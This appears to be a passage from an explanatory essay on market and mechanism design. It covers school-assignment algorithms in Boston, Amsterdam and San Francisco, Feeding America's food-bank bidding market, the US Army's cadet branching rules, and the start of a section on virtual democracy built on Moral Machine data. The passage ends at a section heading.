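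The lies did much less harm under some rules than others. Freer and colleagues compared deferred acceptance with a rule that minimises the sum of everyone's ranks and ignores priorities such as living nearby. The rank-minimising rule gave people places they liked better, with an average rank of 2.35 instead of 2.84, but half of them saw a place they preferred go to someone with a weaker claim to it. Under that rule, 6% of lies led to a higher payment, and lies hurt the liar much more often than under deferred acceptance. Under deferred acceptance, no lie led to a higher payment, and most made no difference to the liar's place.

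## What happened when cities assigned school places by ranked lists?

Most public school districts in the United States assign children to schools by address. Others ask families to rank schools from across the district and use a computer to assign places based on the rankings. Some have done this for decades, so school choice offers a long record of what happens when a public body uses a mechanism to include people in its decisions.

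Families list schools in order of preference. The district sets the number of seats at each school and the rules for who has priority there, such as children who have a sibling at the school or live nearby. A lottery usually breaks ties. The district also chooses the procedure that combines the lists with the priorities, and the same child with the same list can end up at a different school under a different procedure.

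### Two procedures and three pupils

Schools A, B and C have one seat each. Pupils 1 and 2 like A best, then B, then C. Pupil 3 likes B best, then A, then C. At A, the priority order is 1, 2, 3. At B, it is 2, 3, 1. The order at C doesn't matter, because only one pupil ever applies there.

Under immediate acceptance, the computer makes first-choice assignments final before it processes anyone's second choice. Pupils 1 and 2 apply to A, and pupil 1 gets it. Pupil 3 is the only applicant to B and gets it. In the second round pupil 2 applies to B, which is full, and in the third she gets C. She had the strongest claim to B and would have got the seat if she had ranked it first.

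Under deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, no place is final until the applications stop. Each pupil applies to her first choice, and the applicant with the highest priority holds the seat for the time being. Pupils who miss out apply to their next choice, where they can displace someone with lower priority. With honest lists this takes four rounds:

| Round | New applications | Who holds a seat afterwards |
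|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 to A, 3 to B | A: pupil 1; B: pupil 3 |
| 2 | 2 to B | A: pupil 1; B: pupil 2 |
| 3 | 3 to A | A: pupil 1; B: pupil 2 |
| 4 | 3 to C | A: pupil 1; B: pupil 2; C: pupil 3 |

Pupil 2 now gets B with an honest list. Applying to A first did not hurt her chances at B, because her priority there still counted in the second round. Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981, and Alvin Roth in 1982, that honesty is always a pupil's best strategy under this procedure. The outcome is also stable, which means that no school a pupil prefers to her own has an empty seat or admits someone with lower priority than her.

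If the pupils rank schools honestly, Pupil 3 gets his favourite school under immediate acceptance but his last choice under deferred acceptance. Immediate acceptance also gives two pupils their first choice, compared with one under deferred acceptance.

### How Boston came to doubt its procedure

In 1974 a judge ordered Boston to bus pupils for racial balance, and in 1987 an appeals court allowed the city to adopt a plan based on choice. According to *The Boston Public School Match* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2005), the city dropped racial preferences in 1999 and adopted the form of immediate acceptance that economists now call the Boston mechanism. Several British regions had already used similar rules to match medical graduates to posts from the 1960s on, and abandoned them after participants learned to game them.

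Boston families also learned to rank schools strategically. In its guide, the district told parents who wanted a better chance of their "first choice" to "consider choosing less popular schools". The West Zone Parents Group, which had about 180 members, advised families either to put a less popular school first or to follow a popular first choice with a "safe" second one. Its members exchanged emails about which schools were gaining popularity and how many younger siblings would take up places.

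In 2003 the economists Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez published an analysis of the procedure's weaknesses, and the *Boston Globe* reported on it. District officials then invited both of them, along with Parag Pathak and Alvin Roth, to a meeting that October. The four economists, who advocated the change, later gave their account of it in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006).

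The officials doubted at first that parents misreported their preferences. When the economists asked which elementary school was the most popular, the officials named the Lyndon. The economists then asked whether every family nearby ranked it first. The officials said of course not, because you couldn't get into the Lyndon without priority. The district gave the economists its data and asked for proof.

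### What the lists showed

Nobody knew the families' true preferences, so the economists looked for a mistake they could identify without that information. They called a school overdemanded if more pupils ranked it first than it had seats. Under immediate acceptance, such a school fills up in the first round, so ranking it second is useless whatever a family prefers. It can also harm the pupil, whose third choice is considered only in the third round, when its seats may already be taken.

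Many parents evidently knew this. In 2001–02 the Lyndon had 50 seats, and 151 pupils ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second. Parents interested in schools that admitted pupils from the whole city seemed less aware of it. The Timilty middle school had 263 seats, and 618 pupils ranked it first. Another 536 ranked it second, which gave them no chance of getting in. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues point out that these parents had no neighbourhood group to advise them.

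The economists studied 15,135 pupils applying for kindergarten, grade 6 or grade 9. Of these, 2,910 (19%) listed overdemanded schools as both their first and second choices, and 782 of the 2,910 (27%) were not assigned to any school on their list. The same happened to fewer than 2% of the other pupils.

Most of this gap doesn't come from the mistake. Many families who list two popular schools would miss out under any procedure, because seats at those schools are scarce. Only 63 of the 782 would have got a listed school by deleting their second choice. That is a minimum, since families could have improved their lists in other ways. Deleting their first choice would have got 308 of them a listed school, but some may have thought that choice worth the risk.

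Under the old procedure, between 77% and 86% of pupils, depending on the grade, got the school they had ranked first. When the economists ran the same elementary-school lists through deferred acceptance, the share fell from 77.9% to 73.7%. A first choice on a strategic list may not be the family's favourite, so this share partly measures how well parents avoided schools they couldn't get into. A district that judged the procedures by it would have kept the old one.

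### Would anyone mind a trade?

The economists offered Boston two strategy-proof replacements, deferred acceptance and top trading cycles. Top trading cycles lets pupils trade their priorities. The computer links each pupil to her favourite school and each school to the pupil with the highest priority there. Where the links form a loop, every pupil in it gets the school she is linked to, and the computer repeats the process with the remaining pupils and seats.

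Suppose Eva lives next to school A but wants B, while Dan lives next to B but wants A. Nora also wants A, and all three put C last. A's priority order is Eva, Nora, Dan; B's is Dan, Eva, Nora. Top trading cycles gives B to Eva, A to Dan and C to Nora.

Under deferred acceptance, Nora's application to A displaces Dan. He goes to B and displaces Eva, who goes to A and displaces Nora. Nora then fails to get into B and ends up at C, where she would have ended up anyway. Eva now has A and Dan has B, but each would rather have the other's place. If they swapped, both would gain and Nora would lose nothing, though she could still object that Dan had got into A ahead of her with a lower priority.

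A task force of community members met with parents for over a year and initially recommended top trading cycles, which lets pupils trade priorities. The economists asked the Boston School Committee, which had to approve the change, whether anyone would mind if two pupils traded priorities because each preferred the school near the other's home. At first no one seemed to mind, but opinion shifted as the discussion widened. The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, raised the argument that sibling priority applies only to the school the sibling attends and shouldn't be traded away. He recommended deferred acceptance, and the committee voted for it in July 2005.

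The participants in this discussion were deciding what priorities were for, which is a question about the system's objective. But their influence was limited, and the task force didn't get the procedure it had first recommended. Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2018), in *Reserve Design*, add that the consultation had considered six plans for redrawing the city's school zones, and that the School Committee adopted none of them. The change of algorithm was the only recommendation the committee accepted. Hitzig (2019), in *The normative gap*, uses the Boston redesign as a case study to argue that mechanism design can depoliticise public policy.

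### Strategy-proofness as equal access

An argument about fairness between families persuaded the district. Payzant told the committee that a strategy-proof algorithm "levels the playing field" because it reduces the harm to parents who strategise badly or not at all. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues call this equal access, and believe that no public body had previously made strategy-proofness an aim of policy. Officials also expected to give parents simple, correct advice and to learn from honest lists which schools families wanted.

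At a public hearing in June 2005, a parent who had been through the process 12 times with four children described taking dozens of calls from other families each year. The parent had to tell them "don't make your first choice your first choice", which made them angry. The parent said that families who never got this advice fared worse, because they chose a popular school and ended up wherever the district had room.

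The economists expected some families to keep misreporting their preferences out of habit for several years. Misreporting was common under deferred acceptance in Freer and colleagues' later experiment with parents, so equal access depends on families hearing about the change and believing it. Still, parents don't need to misreport under deferred acceptance, whereas under the old procedure they could lose a place by being honest.

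### Who lost from the reform?

The leader of the West Zone Parents Group opposed the change at the same hearing and asked for more resources to help parents make informed choices. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) argue that the conflict arises because some families strategise and others don't. If all families were skilled strategists, the reform should have pleased everyone. Haluk Ergin and Sönmez had shown that immediate acceptance would then lead to a stable outcome, and every pupil likes the result of deferred acceptance at least as much as any other stable outcome.

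Pathak and Sönmez model two kinds of families: sincere families, who list schools in their true order of preference, and sophisticated families, who choose the best list they can given everyone else's. In equilibrium, no sophisticated family can do better by changing its list. They prove that the equilibrium outcomes of immediate acceptance are exactly the stable outcomes of a school system with different priorities. In that system, a pupil from a sincere family has lower priority than every pupil from a sophisticated family at every school except her first choice.

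For example, suppose pupil 3 in the three-pupil case also likes A best, so that all three pupils have the same preferences. He knows he has the lowest priority at A, so he ranks B first and gets it. Pupil 2 ranks the schools honestly, loses A to pupil 1, and then finds B full, even though she had the highest priority there. Under deferred acceptance, pupil 2 would get B and pupil 3 would get C.

In general, no sophisticated pupil does better under deferred acceptance than in the best equilibrium of immediate acceptance, so compared with that equilibrium, the reform can only hurt these families or leave them where they were. Other equilibria can be worse for them, but in simulations with Boston data from 2005 to 2007, the difference affected fewer than one pupil per grade on average. Pathak and Sönmez also show that a sincere family that learns to strategise does at least as well as before,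 sometimes at the expense of families who were already sophisticated and never to their benefit. A parents' group that taught everyone its methods could therefore leave its own members worse off.

Sincere families can also lose from the reform. In the original three-pupil case, everyone is honest, but switching to deferred acceptance moves pupil 3 from his favourite school to his last choice because he no longer benefits from pupil 2 wasting her priority.

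How common such losses are depends on the school system. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm studied large random markets with coarse priorities, in which many pupils have equal claims, in *Playing on a Level Field* (2020). They found that many sincere pupils can prefer immediate acceptance and many can prefer deferred acceptance, and the same is true of sophisticated pupils. Some groups may even benefit from being sincere if others know that they are, for example because strategic rivals might avoid a school they expect sincere applicants to fill.

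Theory alone therefore can't establish that disadvantaged families gain from the switch. That also requires evidence of what families really want, which Boston's lists could not provide.

### Amsterdam's forbidden swaps

Evidence from Amsterdam supports the argument for equal access more directly than anything in the Boston data. Until 2015 the city assigned pupils to secondary schools by a version of immediate acceptance. In *The Performance of School Assignment Mechanisms in Practice*, de Haan, Gautier and colleagues (2015) combined pupils' choices with a survey of which schools they preferred, and found that about 8% applied to a school other than their favourite. They compared the old procedure with deferred acceptance, using one lottery for the whole city. Deferred acceptance gave higher average welfare, and pupils from disadvantaged backgrounds gained most. A later version of the study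 attributes the difference to strategic mistakes, and estimates that switching would bring over 90% of the gain that pupils could get by playing the old procedure well.

Amsterdam adopted deferred acceptance in 2015, but with a separate lottery at each school. Gautier, de Haan and colleagues (2015), in *Simulatie analyse matching en plaatsing voortgezet onderwijs Amsterdam 2015*, record that a notary carried out the draw and the matching on 3 June. Separate lotteries can create Eva and Dan's situation by chance. A girl might draw a good number at a school she likes less, while a classmate draws one at the school she wants. Parents discovered that some classmates wanted to swap school places with each other and that the rules didn't allow it.

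Within a week, OSVO (2015), the association of the city's secondary schools, said in a press release that the parents' question was understandable but that swaps would be unjust. Families unhappy with their place could give it up and apply to a school that still had room. More than 30 parents then took the association to court.

The judge refused to allow swaps, on the grounds that they would harm pupils higher on the waiting lists, such as Nora in the earlier example, and make the system unusable in future years. If pupils expected to be able to swap, they could list a popular school they didn't want, hoping to win a place there and trade it, so an honest list would no longer be the safe choice. The rules had also been clear. *Geen loting, maar aangepaste matching voor middelbare scholen in Amsterdam*, a position paper that favours keeping a modified matching system, says the judge understood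 well why swaps after the assignment were impossible.

The parents lost in court, but the public outcry helped change the rules. OSVO first chose a different procedure for 2016, then reversed its decision in November 2015 because the city council wanted matching. *Reducing the role of random numbers in matching algorithms for school admission* (2016) explains that the city kept deferred acceptance but gave up the separate lotteries. With one lottery number per pupil and no other priorities, deferred acceptance gives the same result as the lottery for the three flats, and no two pupils will want to trade.

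The drawback of a single lottery is that a pupil with a bad number has it at every school. De Haan and colleagues had found this trade-off before the dispute. A single lottery gave more pupils their favourite school, while separate lotteries gave more pupils a place among their top two, top three and so on. Parents could point to two children who wanted to swap schools, but not to the children who would have got their second choice under separate lotteries and now got something worse.

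In Amsterdam, priority later came to count only at a pupil's first choice, alongside a guarantee of a place. *Suggesties voor aanpassingen* (Van der Klaauw and Oosterbeek, 2020), a note requested by an OSVO board member, observes that this gave pupils some reason to strategise again. A pupil with priority at her second-favourite school had to rank it first to use that priority, which is the problem pupil 2 faced under immediate acceptance.

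### Boston's walk zones

Parents in Amsterdam could see the feature of the system they objected to. But in Boston, a detail of the procedure kept a public compromise from working for more than a decade before anyone explained it.

In 1999, the School Committee compromised between residents who wanted children to attend schools near home and those who wanted choice across the city. It gave children from a school's walk zone, the area around the school, priority for half of that school's seats, and opened the other half to everyone on equal terms. Walk-zone children could also compete for the open seats, so they should have received more than half of the total. Yet at popular schools their share stayed at around 50%.

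Dur and colleagues traced the puzzle to the order in which the computer filled the seats. Suppose a school has 100 seats, 100 applicants from the walk zone and 100 from elsewhere, and each group holds 50 of the best 100 lottery numbers. Boston's computer first gave the 50 walk-zone seats to the walk-zone children with the best numbers. The other 50 walk-zone children all had numbers outside the best 100, so they lost every open seat to children from elsewhere. Each group got 50 places, as it would have in a lottery without priority.

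If the computer had filled the open seats first, each group would have got 25 of them. The remaining 75 walk-zone children would then have had priority for the 50 reserved seats, bringing their group's total to 75, even though the reserve is the same size in both cases.

To measure the effect in the real system, Dur and colleagues took the lists that families had submitted from 2009 to 2012 and reran the assignment with the priority removed from all seats, then with it applied to all seats. They could do this because families had little reason to misreport under deferred acceptance, so the same lists should remain valid under the alternative rules. The table gives the share of pupils who would have gone to a different school:

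| Entry grade | No walk-zone priority | Walk-zone priority at every seat |
|---|---|---|
| K1 (age four) | 3% | 19% |
| K2 (age five) | 4% | 17% |
| Grade 6 | 1% | 10% |

The supposed half-and-half split therefore had almost the same effect as no priority. An earlier version of the study, *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013), found that reversing the processing order alone would move the outcome almost three-quarters of the way from no priority to full priority.

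Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues had disclosed the order in a 2006 footnote, which said that the procedure treated each such school as two half-schools and assumed that every pupil preferred the half with walk-zone priority. Pathak and Sönmez co-wrote both papers, and in the later one they and their co-authors admit that the size of the effect surprised them too.

Meanwhile, in 2012, Boston's mayor called for assigning children to schools closer to home, and the city held more than 70 public meetings and heard from over 3,000 parents. The district proposed five plans, all of which would have cut the number of schools a family could rank, to reduce competition from outside each neighbourhood. For most of this debate, people were arguing over a walk-zone priority that had almost no effect. When the economists' findings became public, the city had to decide whether it wanted a walk-zone priority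 that worked, and in 2013 it abandoned the priority.

Unlike the failure that the 2005 reform addressed, this one did not let families gain by lying, so they could safely follow the advice to be honest. But the residents who had helped shape the compromise did not get what they had agreed to, and they could have found out only by examining the code or rerunning the assignment.

### Why San Francisco voted to replace its system

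*Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism* (Robertson, Albiston and colleagues, 2023) explains that school districts adopted ranked lists partly to create more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools. But San Francisco's district found that families struggled to navigate the system and that segregation had increased since it began. Pupils from historically marginalised groups were concentrated in under-served schools. In 2018 the district voted to stop using the system and design a new one.

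It is unclear how much of the rise in segregation the ranked lists caused, because changes in a city's population and housing can also affect it. Assigning pupils by address would also have produced segregated schools, because the neighbourhoods were segregated. The district had hoped that letting families choose schools would counteract this, but it did not.

Part of the problem is that making a good list takes work. Parents have to find out about schools before they can rank them, and New York has more than 800 high-school programmes to choose from (Garg, 2025, *Heterogeneous participation and allocation skews*). Parents have to do this work even when the procedure is strategy-proof.

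A district can fail to achieve its aims even when families are well informed and rank schools honestly. Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods with 100 families each, and one school in each. Every family would like its child to attend a school that mixes the two neighbourhoods, but none wants its child to be one of a few who cross the city, so each ranks the nearby school first. Deferred acceptance gives all 200 children their first choice, and the schools remain separate. The families might all have preferred a plan that sent half the children from each neighbourhood across the city, but they could not express that preference by ranking schools.

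Robertson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from two years of research in two neighbouring American school districts, including 27 interviews with parents and people who helped them enrol their children. They argue that goals such as integration are very hard to achieve by combining lists in which each family can express only its own interests. They propose that community members first work out collective goals through deliberation. Designers would then build those goals into the assignment procedure, and families would still rank schools for their own children.

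## How have stakeholders helped write the rules?

Parents in Boston could comment on a new school-assignment procedure, but economists designed it and officials chose it. Directors of American food banks had a larger role in 2004. Some of them helped write the rules of a market for donated food, and the food banks then voted to adopt it. In the US Army, economists redesigned a procedure to meet goals the Army already had, and the cadets it affects influenced the reform mainly by answering surveys.

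### A queue for donated food

Feeding America is a charity that collects surplus food from manufacturers and distributors and passes it to more than 200 regional food banks, which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the queue it used to allocate this food until 2005. Each food bank had a "Goal Factor", roughly the number of poor people in its area compared with the national average. The less food it had received relative to this number, the higher it stood in the queue. When a donor offered a truckload, Feeding America contacted the food bank at the front, which had four to six hours to accept and had to pay for transport. If it refused, it lost its place just as if it had accepted, because Feeding America needed someone to clear the food from the donor's warehouse.

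As intended, the queue provided the same number of pounds of food for every client. A food bank with a 10% higher Goal Factor received about 10% more food. Prendergast (2016) adds in a working paper, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, that food banks widely saw the queue as fair because the measures behind it were transparent and staff rarely departed from them.

But Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the rest. It once offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. It could send milk to a food bank whose refrigerators were full, and it counted a pound of potato chips the same as a pound of peanut butter. Some food banks were "food rich" because they had good contacts with local donors, but Feeding America had no data to justify giving them less. The queue was also slow. Altmann notes in *Choice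 by Design* that only about ten food banks could consider a load before it went back to the donor.

Feeding America needed a system in which asking for one load of food meant giving up another. If it had just asked who wanted a truckload of macaroni and cheese, Prendergast writes in the Chicago Booth essay *Market Forces Can Help Fill Food Banks*, every food bank would have said yes.

### What the directors objected to

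The redesign group of eight food-bank directors, three Feeding America staff and four University of Chicago academics, including Prendergast, met for over a year. When the academics suggested a market, many directors resisted. John Arnold, who ran a food bank in western Michigan, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank."

Charging real money would have favoured food banks that were good at raising funds, which are often not the ones in the poorest areas. The group therefore created an artificial currency, called shares, which food banks can spend only on food in this market. Feeding America issues shares in proportion to Goal Factor, so the food banks with the most need have the most to spend. The objective also changed, from giving each client an equal weight of food under the queue to giving food banks equal spending power for each client and letting them decide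 what to buy.

As the talks went on, it emerged that most of the directors' objections were about details that could favour large food banks over small ones. The group wrote a rule for each:

- A large food bank could assign someone to watch an open auction and outbid the others at the last second. The group chose sealed bids, due at noon and 4 pm, with all the food posted at least two hours earlier.
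- A small food bank might never save enough shares for the most popular loads. Food banks with a below-median Goal Factor can borrow shares without interest and repay them with at least half of their later allocations.
- A small food bank might have no use for a whole truckload, so two or more can bid together and split it.
- Some directors had never bid online for anything. They could ask a Feeding America employee to bid for them, and everyone practised on a trial version for three months.
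- A formula can't foresee a factory closure or a hurricane. A committee of three directors could grant extra shares on appeal.

Prendergast, one of the academics in the group, wanted the winner to pay the second-highest bid, which would have left less room for strategic bidding. Other members thought "you pay what you bid" was clearer, and the group chose that rule.

Members also wanted to help food banks with few other donors, but they could not agree on a statistic that identified them. Someone always knew of an exception, such as a food bank that was close to a big distributor but got little from it. So they let food banks sell their own surplus through the market and taxed the proceeds at 10%, reasoning that a food bank with food to sell probably had enough. Prendergast writes that none of the academics had understood the many pitfalls that could have made the plan fail, and that they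 relied on the directors and staff to point these out. The food banks approved the proposal by a large majority.

### One round of bidding

In an invented round of bidding, three food banks called City, Valley and Plains have 50%, 30% and 20% of the total need. They bid for a load of cereal, a load of potatoes and a load of soft drinks that none of them much wants. A negative bid is a request to be paid for taking a load. The real market accepts bids as low as −2,000 shares, except on fresh produce.

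| | City | Valley | Plains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares at the start | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Bid for cereal | 4,500 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Bid for potatoes | 300 | 500 | none |
| Bid for soft drinks | −500 | −800 | none |
| Shares received at midnight | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Shares at the end | 13,000 | 7,000 | 500, with a debt of 500 |

Plains wins the cereal by borrowing 1,000 shares. Valley spends 500 shares on the potatoes. City receives 500 shares for taking the soft drinks because it asked for less than Valley. The three food banks have spent a net 5,000 + 500 − 500 = 5,000 shares, which the system returns to them at midnight in proportion to need. Plains receives 1,000 and uses half to repay part of its debt.

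Plains could have won the cereal with 4,501 shares, so it spent 499 more than it needed to. The rule is therefore not strategy-proof, and food banks have to guess what others will bid. The group tried to make guessing easier. The website shows past prices, and Feeding America keeps prices steady by adjusting the number of shares to the supply of food. If supply rises by 5% in a year, so does the number of shares.

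### What changed after 2005

Bidding showed that food banks wanted some kinds of food much more than others. From 2005 to 2011, one pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Produce was cheap because most food banks already had plenty from other donors, not because they had little use for it.

Through their own choices, a quarter of the food banks received less than half as many pounds as the queue would have given them, and another quarter received about twice as many. After the change, a food bank with a 10% higher Goal Factor received only about 4% more food by weight, because larger food banks bought more expensive food or left shares unspent. Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, the published version of the working paper, reports that small food banks obtained 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. A food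 bank can get more pounds just by buying potatoes instead of cereal, but Prendergast estimates that those that concentrated on cheap food received 66% more of it than under the queue and also 10% more of the expensive kind, because food-rich banks saved their shares and this kept prices down.

Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds of food, from the 200 to 220 million pounds a year that the queue had handled. About 50 million pounds of the increase came in the market's first seven months, which suggests that the market helped, but there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. Food banks selling their own surplus added only about 12 million pounds a year. Speed may explain some of the rest. Under the market, most loads left the donor within 12 hours, whereas some had previously waited three days, and Feeding America could accept offers it would once have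 turned down because it might not place them in time.

Prendergast used the cost of driving to convert shares into dollars so that he could put a value on better matching. An extra mile by truck costs about 80 cents. Suppose, as an invented example, that a food bank bids 1,000 shares for a nearby load and 900 for an identical load that requires 500 more miles of driving. It treats 100 shares as worth $400, or $4 a share. The essay for Chicago Booth put the gain from better matching at about $70 million a year. The 2022 paper puts it at $115 million, a 21% increase in the value of the food, with another $16 million saved because food banks collected from closer donors.

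Altmann instead used data from 26,617 auctions held from 2014 to 2017. He couldn't see what was in the food banks' warehouses, so he inferred it from their bids. A food bank that wins a load typically stops bidding for similar food for a while, and the length of the pause indicates how quickly it uses up its stock and how much it gets from other donors. Altmann then simulated the old queue with the same food banks. He estimates that switching to the market was worth as much to them as a 32.7% increase in the amount of food, and that 87.9% of them were better off. His earlier draft put the gain at 17.1%, so the estimate depends heavily on the model.

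Altmann attributes 36% of the improvement to bidding, which lets food banks show how much they want a load, and 48% to letting them see many loads at once. In the queue, a food bank had to decide on one load without knowing when the next offer would come, and it was about three times as willing to accept whatever it was offered. This matters for food charities in other countries, most of which still allocate one load at a time.

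Food banks used some of the safeguards much more than others. Credit financed 4% of winning bids in the first 18 months and about 11% from 2008 to 2011, or almost a quarter of the wins by food banks that qualified for it. Joint bids made up at most 2%. No food bank let Feeding America bid for it except when a director was on holiday, and the appeals committee never met. Prendergast concludes that the market did not disadvantage small food banks. The results support this for the long run, but in the first six months many small food banks left their shares unspent because they were still learning to bid. Garg also points out that large food banks have dedicated bidding staff and small ones don't.

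Discount stores have since begun buying much of the surplus that companies used to donate, so the quality of donations has fallen, and some wealthier food banks have stopped taking part in the market. It was still running in November 2025, when Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) followed a manager in Missouri through a day's bidding. He won a load of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost a load of baby formula to a food bank in New York, which paid 40,000 and spent more on formula that day than he had in his whole account.

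### How the Army assigns cadets to branches

Each year the US Army assigns thousands of graduating cadets to branches such as infantry or engineering. In *Redesigning the US Army's Branching Process*, Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez (2024) describe how the goals of this process developed. Until the late 1970s, cadets at the military academy at West Point gathered in an auditorium and chose their branches in order of merit, a ranking based on their academic, physical and military performance. Cadets later submitted ranked lists of branches instead, but the Army still assigned them in order of merit.

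By 2006 too many junior officers were leaving, so the Army gave West Point cadets who offered to serve three extra years priority for a quarter of each branch's positions. Cadets wanted a branch they liked, preferably without extra years of service. Defenders of ranking cadets by merit objected that weaker cadets could now "buy" a branch. The branches wanted cadets whose talents suited them and began rating cadets as high, medium or low. For the class of 2020, the Army put these ratings ahead of merit in deciding priority.

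The 2006 rule asked cadets to rank branches and, separately, to mark those for which they would serve longer. Suppose five cadets apply to a branch with four positions, one of them reserved for cadets who offer extra years, if any do. Only the cadet ranked fourth in merit has made the offer. The top three get the ordinary positions, and she gets the reserved one and owes three more years. She would have got it without the offer, because she outranks the fifth cadet, who didn't offer extra years either.

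The lists also did not show whether a cadet would rather have her first-choice branch with three extra years of service or her second choice without them. In 2013 Sönmez and Tobias Switzer proposed a rule that would let cadets state this preference, but the Army declined for several years. Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez (2021), in *Mechanism Design meets Priority Design*, explain that only about 22 cadets a year were needlessly assigned extra years, and that the Army could cancel these by hand. The format of the lists could also have caused the Army to assign cadets to the wrong branch, but nobody could prove that this had happened, because the lists did not contain the necessary preferences.

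The Army made matters worse in 2020 when it added the branches' ratings. Under the new rule, offering extra years improved a cadet's priority for every position in the branch, but the Army still required extra years from only a quarter of those assigned there, starting with the lowest-ranked volunteers. Suppose six cadets with the same rating apply for four positions, and all except the top two offer extra years. The four volunteers get the positions ahead of the two best cadets, but only the lowest-ranked volunteer has to serve longer. Under the 2006 rule, the top four would have got the positions, and the fourth would have owed the extra years.

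Needless charges became almost four times as common. Greenberg, who taught at West Point, designed surveys of the cadets, and the answers showed that these flaws could undermine trust in the system. West Point's leaders decided that rewarding cadets for misreporting their preferences damaged their trust in each other and in the Army, and then began working with Pathak and Sönmez.

Since the class of 2021, cadets have ranked combinations of branch and length of service. In the example with five cadets, the fourth would now apply for the normal term first. If the fifth never offers extra years, she keeps the position at no extra cost. If he does offer them, he displaces her, and the computer moves to the next entry on her list, which might be the same branch with three more years or a different branch for the normal term. Greenberg and colleagues prove that this is the only rule that meets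 five conditions:

- no cadet gets a combination she finds unacceptable;
- no position stays empty if an unassigned cadet wants it on normal terms;
- no cadet prefers the assignment of someone with lower basic priority at that branch;
- offers of extra service count exactly as much as Army policy says they should;
- no cadet can gain by misreporting.

The Army had worried that the longer lists would be too complicated. Not every cadet made use of them, but many valued the option.

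### Changing only what fails

The Army reform followed what Sönmez calls minimalist market design, which changes only the parts of an institution that defeat its mission. Designers often have to study the institution's history to learn what that mission is. Sönmez developed the approach for economists whom nobody has hired. Officials tend to defend their existing rules against unsolicited criticism, though they are more open to it when they have commissioned a redesign, so an outsider is more persuasive if she can show that a rule fails by the officials' own standards.

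Designers also have a reason unrelated to persuasion for limiting changes to existing rules. Long-standing rules often contain unwritten compromises, which a designer who starts afresh may upset without noticing. The Feeding America group could replace the queue altogether because the charity had asked for a redesign and the participating directors knew what each change would disturb.

Greenberg and colleagues present the Army reform as the first case in which designers deliberately followed the method from start to finish. The reform is weaker evidence of the method's power to persuade, because the Army did not act on the 2013 critique until its own 2020 rule had made the failures more frequent and easier to see.

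### Whose objectives count?

The method is easiest to apply when stakeholders agree, but in the Army they did not. Supporters of the merit order wanted few positions open to cadets who offered extra years of service, while officials concerned with retention wanted more. Greenberg and colleagues treated the number of such positions, and the advantage an offer gives, as compromises the Army had already reached, rather than trying to settle the dispute themselves. They designed a rule that works for any values of the two and showed the Army what would happen if it changed them. For the class of 2021, the Army raised the share of these positions at West Point from 25% to 35% and let cadets with a medium rating overtake those with a high one by offering extra years.

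This kept the economists from imposing their own view of how much merit should count, but it also left the decision with whoever already had the power to make it. Cadets gained a rule under which they could answer honestly, while the Army used the same reform to get more years of service from them. Because the method takes an institution's mission from its insiders, any other group has to rely on an insider to raise its concerns. The needless charges show how this can fail. They went against the interests of the cadets who faced them, but the Army changed the rule only when its leaders saw the loss of trust as a problem for the Army.

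Food-bank directors also act on behalf of others, and in some respects they are well placed to do so. They know what is in their warehouses, and they bear the cost when food spoils or a truck makes a wasted trip, but they may not know what their clients would choose. *Mechanism Design with Delegated Bidding* (2024) points out that a food bank must express the wishes of a whole population in a single number, even if some clients badly want a load and others have no use for it. The estimated gains have the same limitation because they measure what the food was worth to the food banks that bid for it. No one in the redesign group represented the people who eat the food, and those people had no vote on its proposal.

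## Can a model of each stakeholder vote in that person's place?

Food banks in Feeding America's market have to bid for every load they want. Other organisations make decisions so often, or so fast, that they can't consult everyone concerned each time. Virtual democracy is a method for such cases. It learns a model of each person's judgements and lets the models vote on new cases, in four steps:

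1. People choose between two options in each of a few dozen sample cases.
2. A computer fits a model to each person's choices.
3. When a new case comes up, each model ranks the options.
4. A voting rule combines the rankings into a decision.

A tenant who ranks flats reports only what she wants for herself. In virtual democracy, people usually judge cases that concern others, such as which of two charities should get a load of food. Their answers determine how the system weighs need against distance, and so help to set its objective.

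### The Moral Machine

The method grew out of Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In a typical case, the car can either hit a barrier and kill its passengers or swerve and kill pedestrians. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues had suggested letting models of people's moral values vote on such dilemmas. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) implemented this idea in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, using 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people.

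They described each outcome by 23 features, including how many people of each type would die and whether they were crossing the road legally. Each person's model is a list of weights, one per feature. If x lists the features of an outcome and βᵢ lists person i's weights, the outcome's score is βᵢ · x, which means each feature times its weight, added up. Because people aren't perfectly consistent, the model gives only a probability that person i will choose x over another outcome z:

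P(i chooses x over z) = Φ(βᵢ · (x − z))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. It equals 1/2 when the two scores are the same and approaches 1 as x's lead grows. The computer looks for the weights that make the person's actual choices most likely.

Visitors to the website made only about 14 choices each. In tests with simulated voters, whose true weights were known, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time after 30 choices per voter and 92.4% after 100. So the models of individual visitors were probably rough, though Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people.

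A car can't run 1.3 million models in an emergency, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged everyone's weights into a single model beforehand. On the Moral Machine data, the averaged model chose the same winner as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. This test can't show whether the individual models predicted people's votes correctly, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on the new cases.

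### Three models and four recipients

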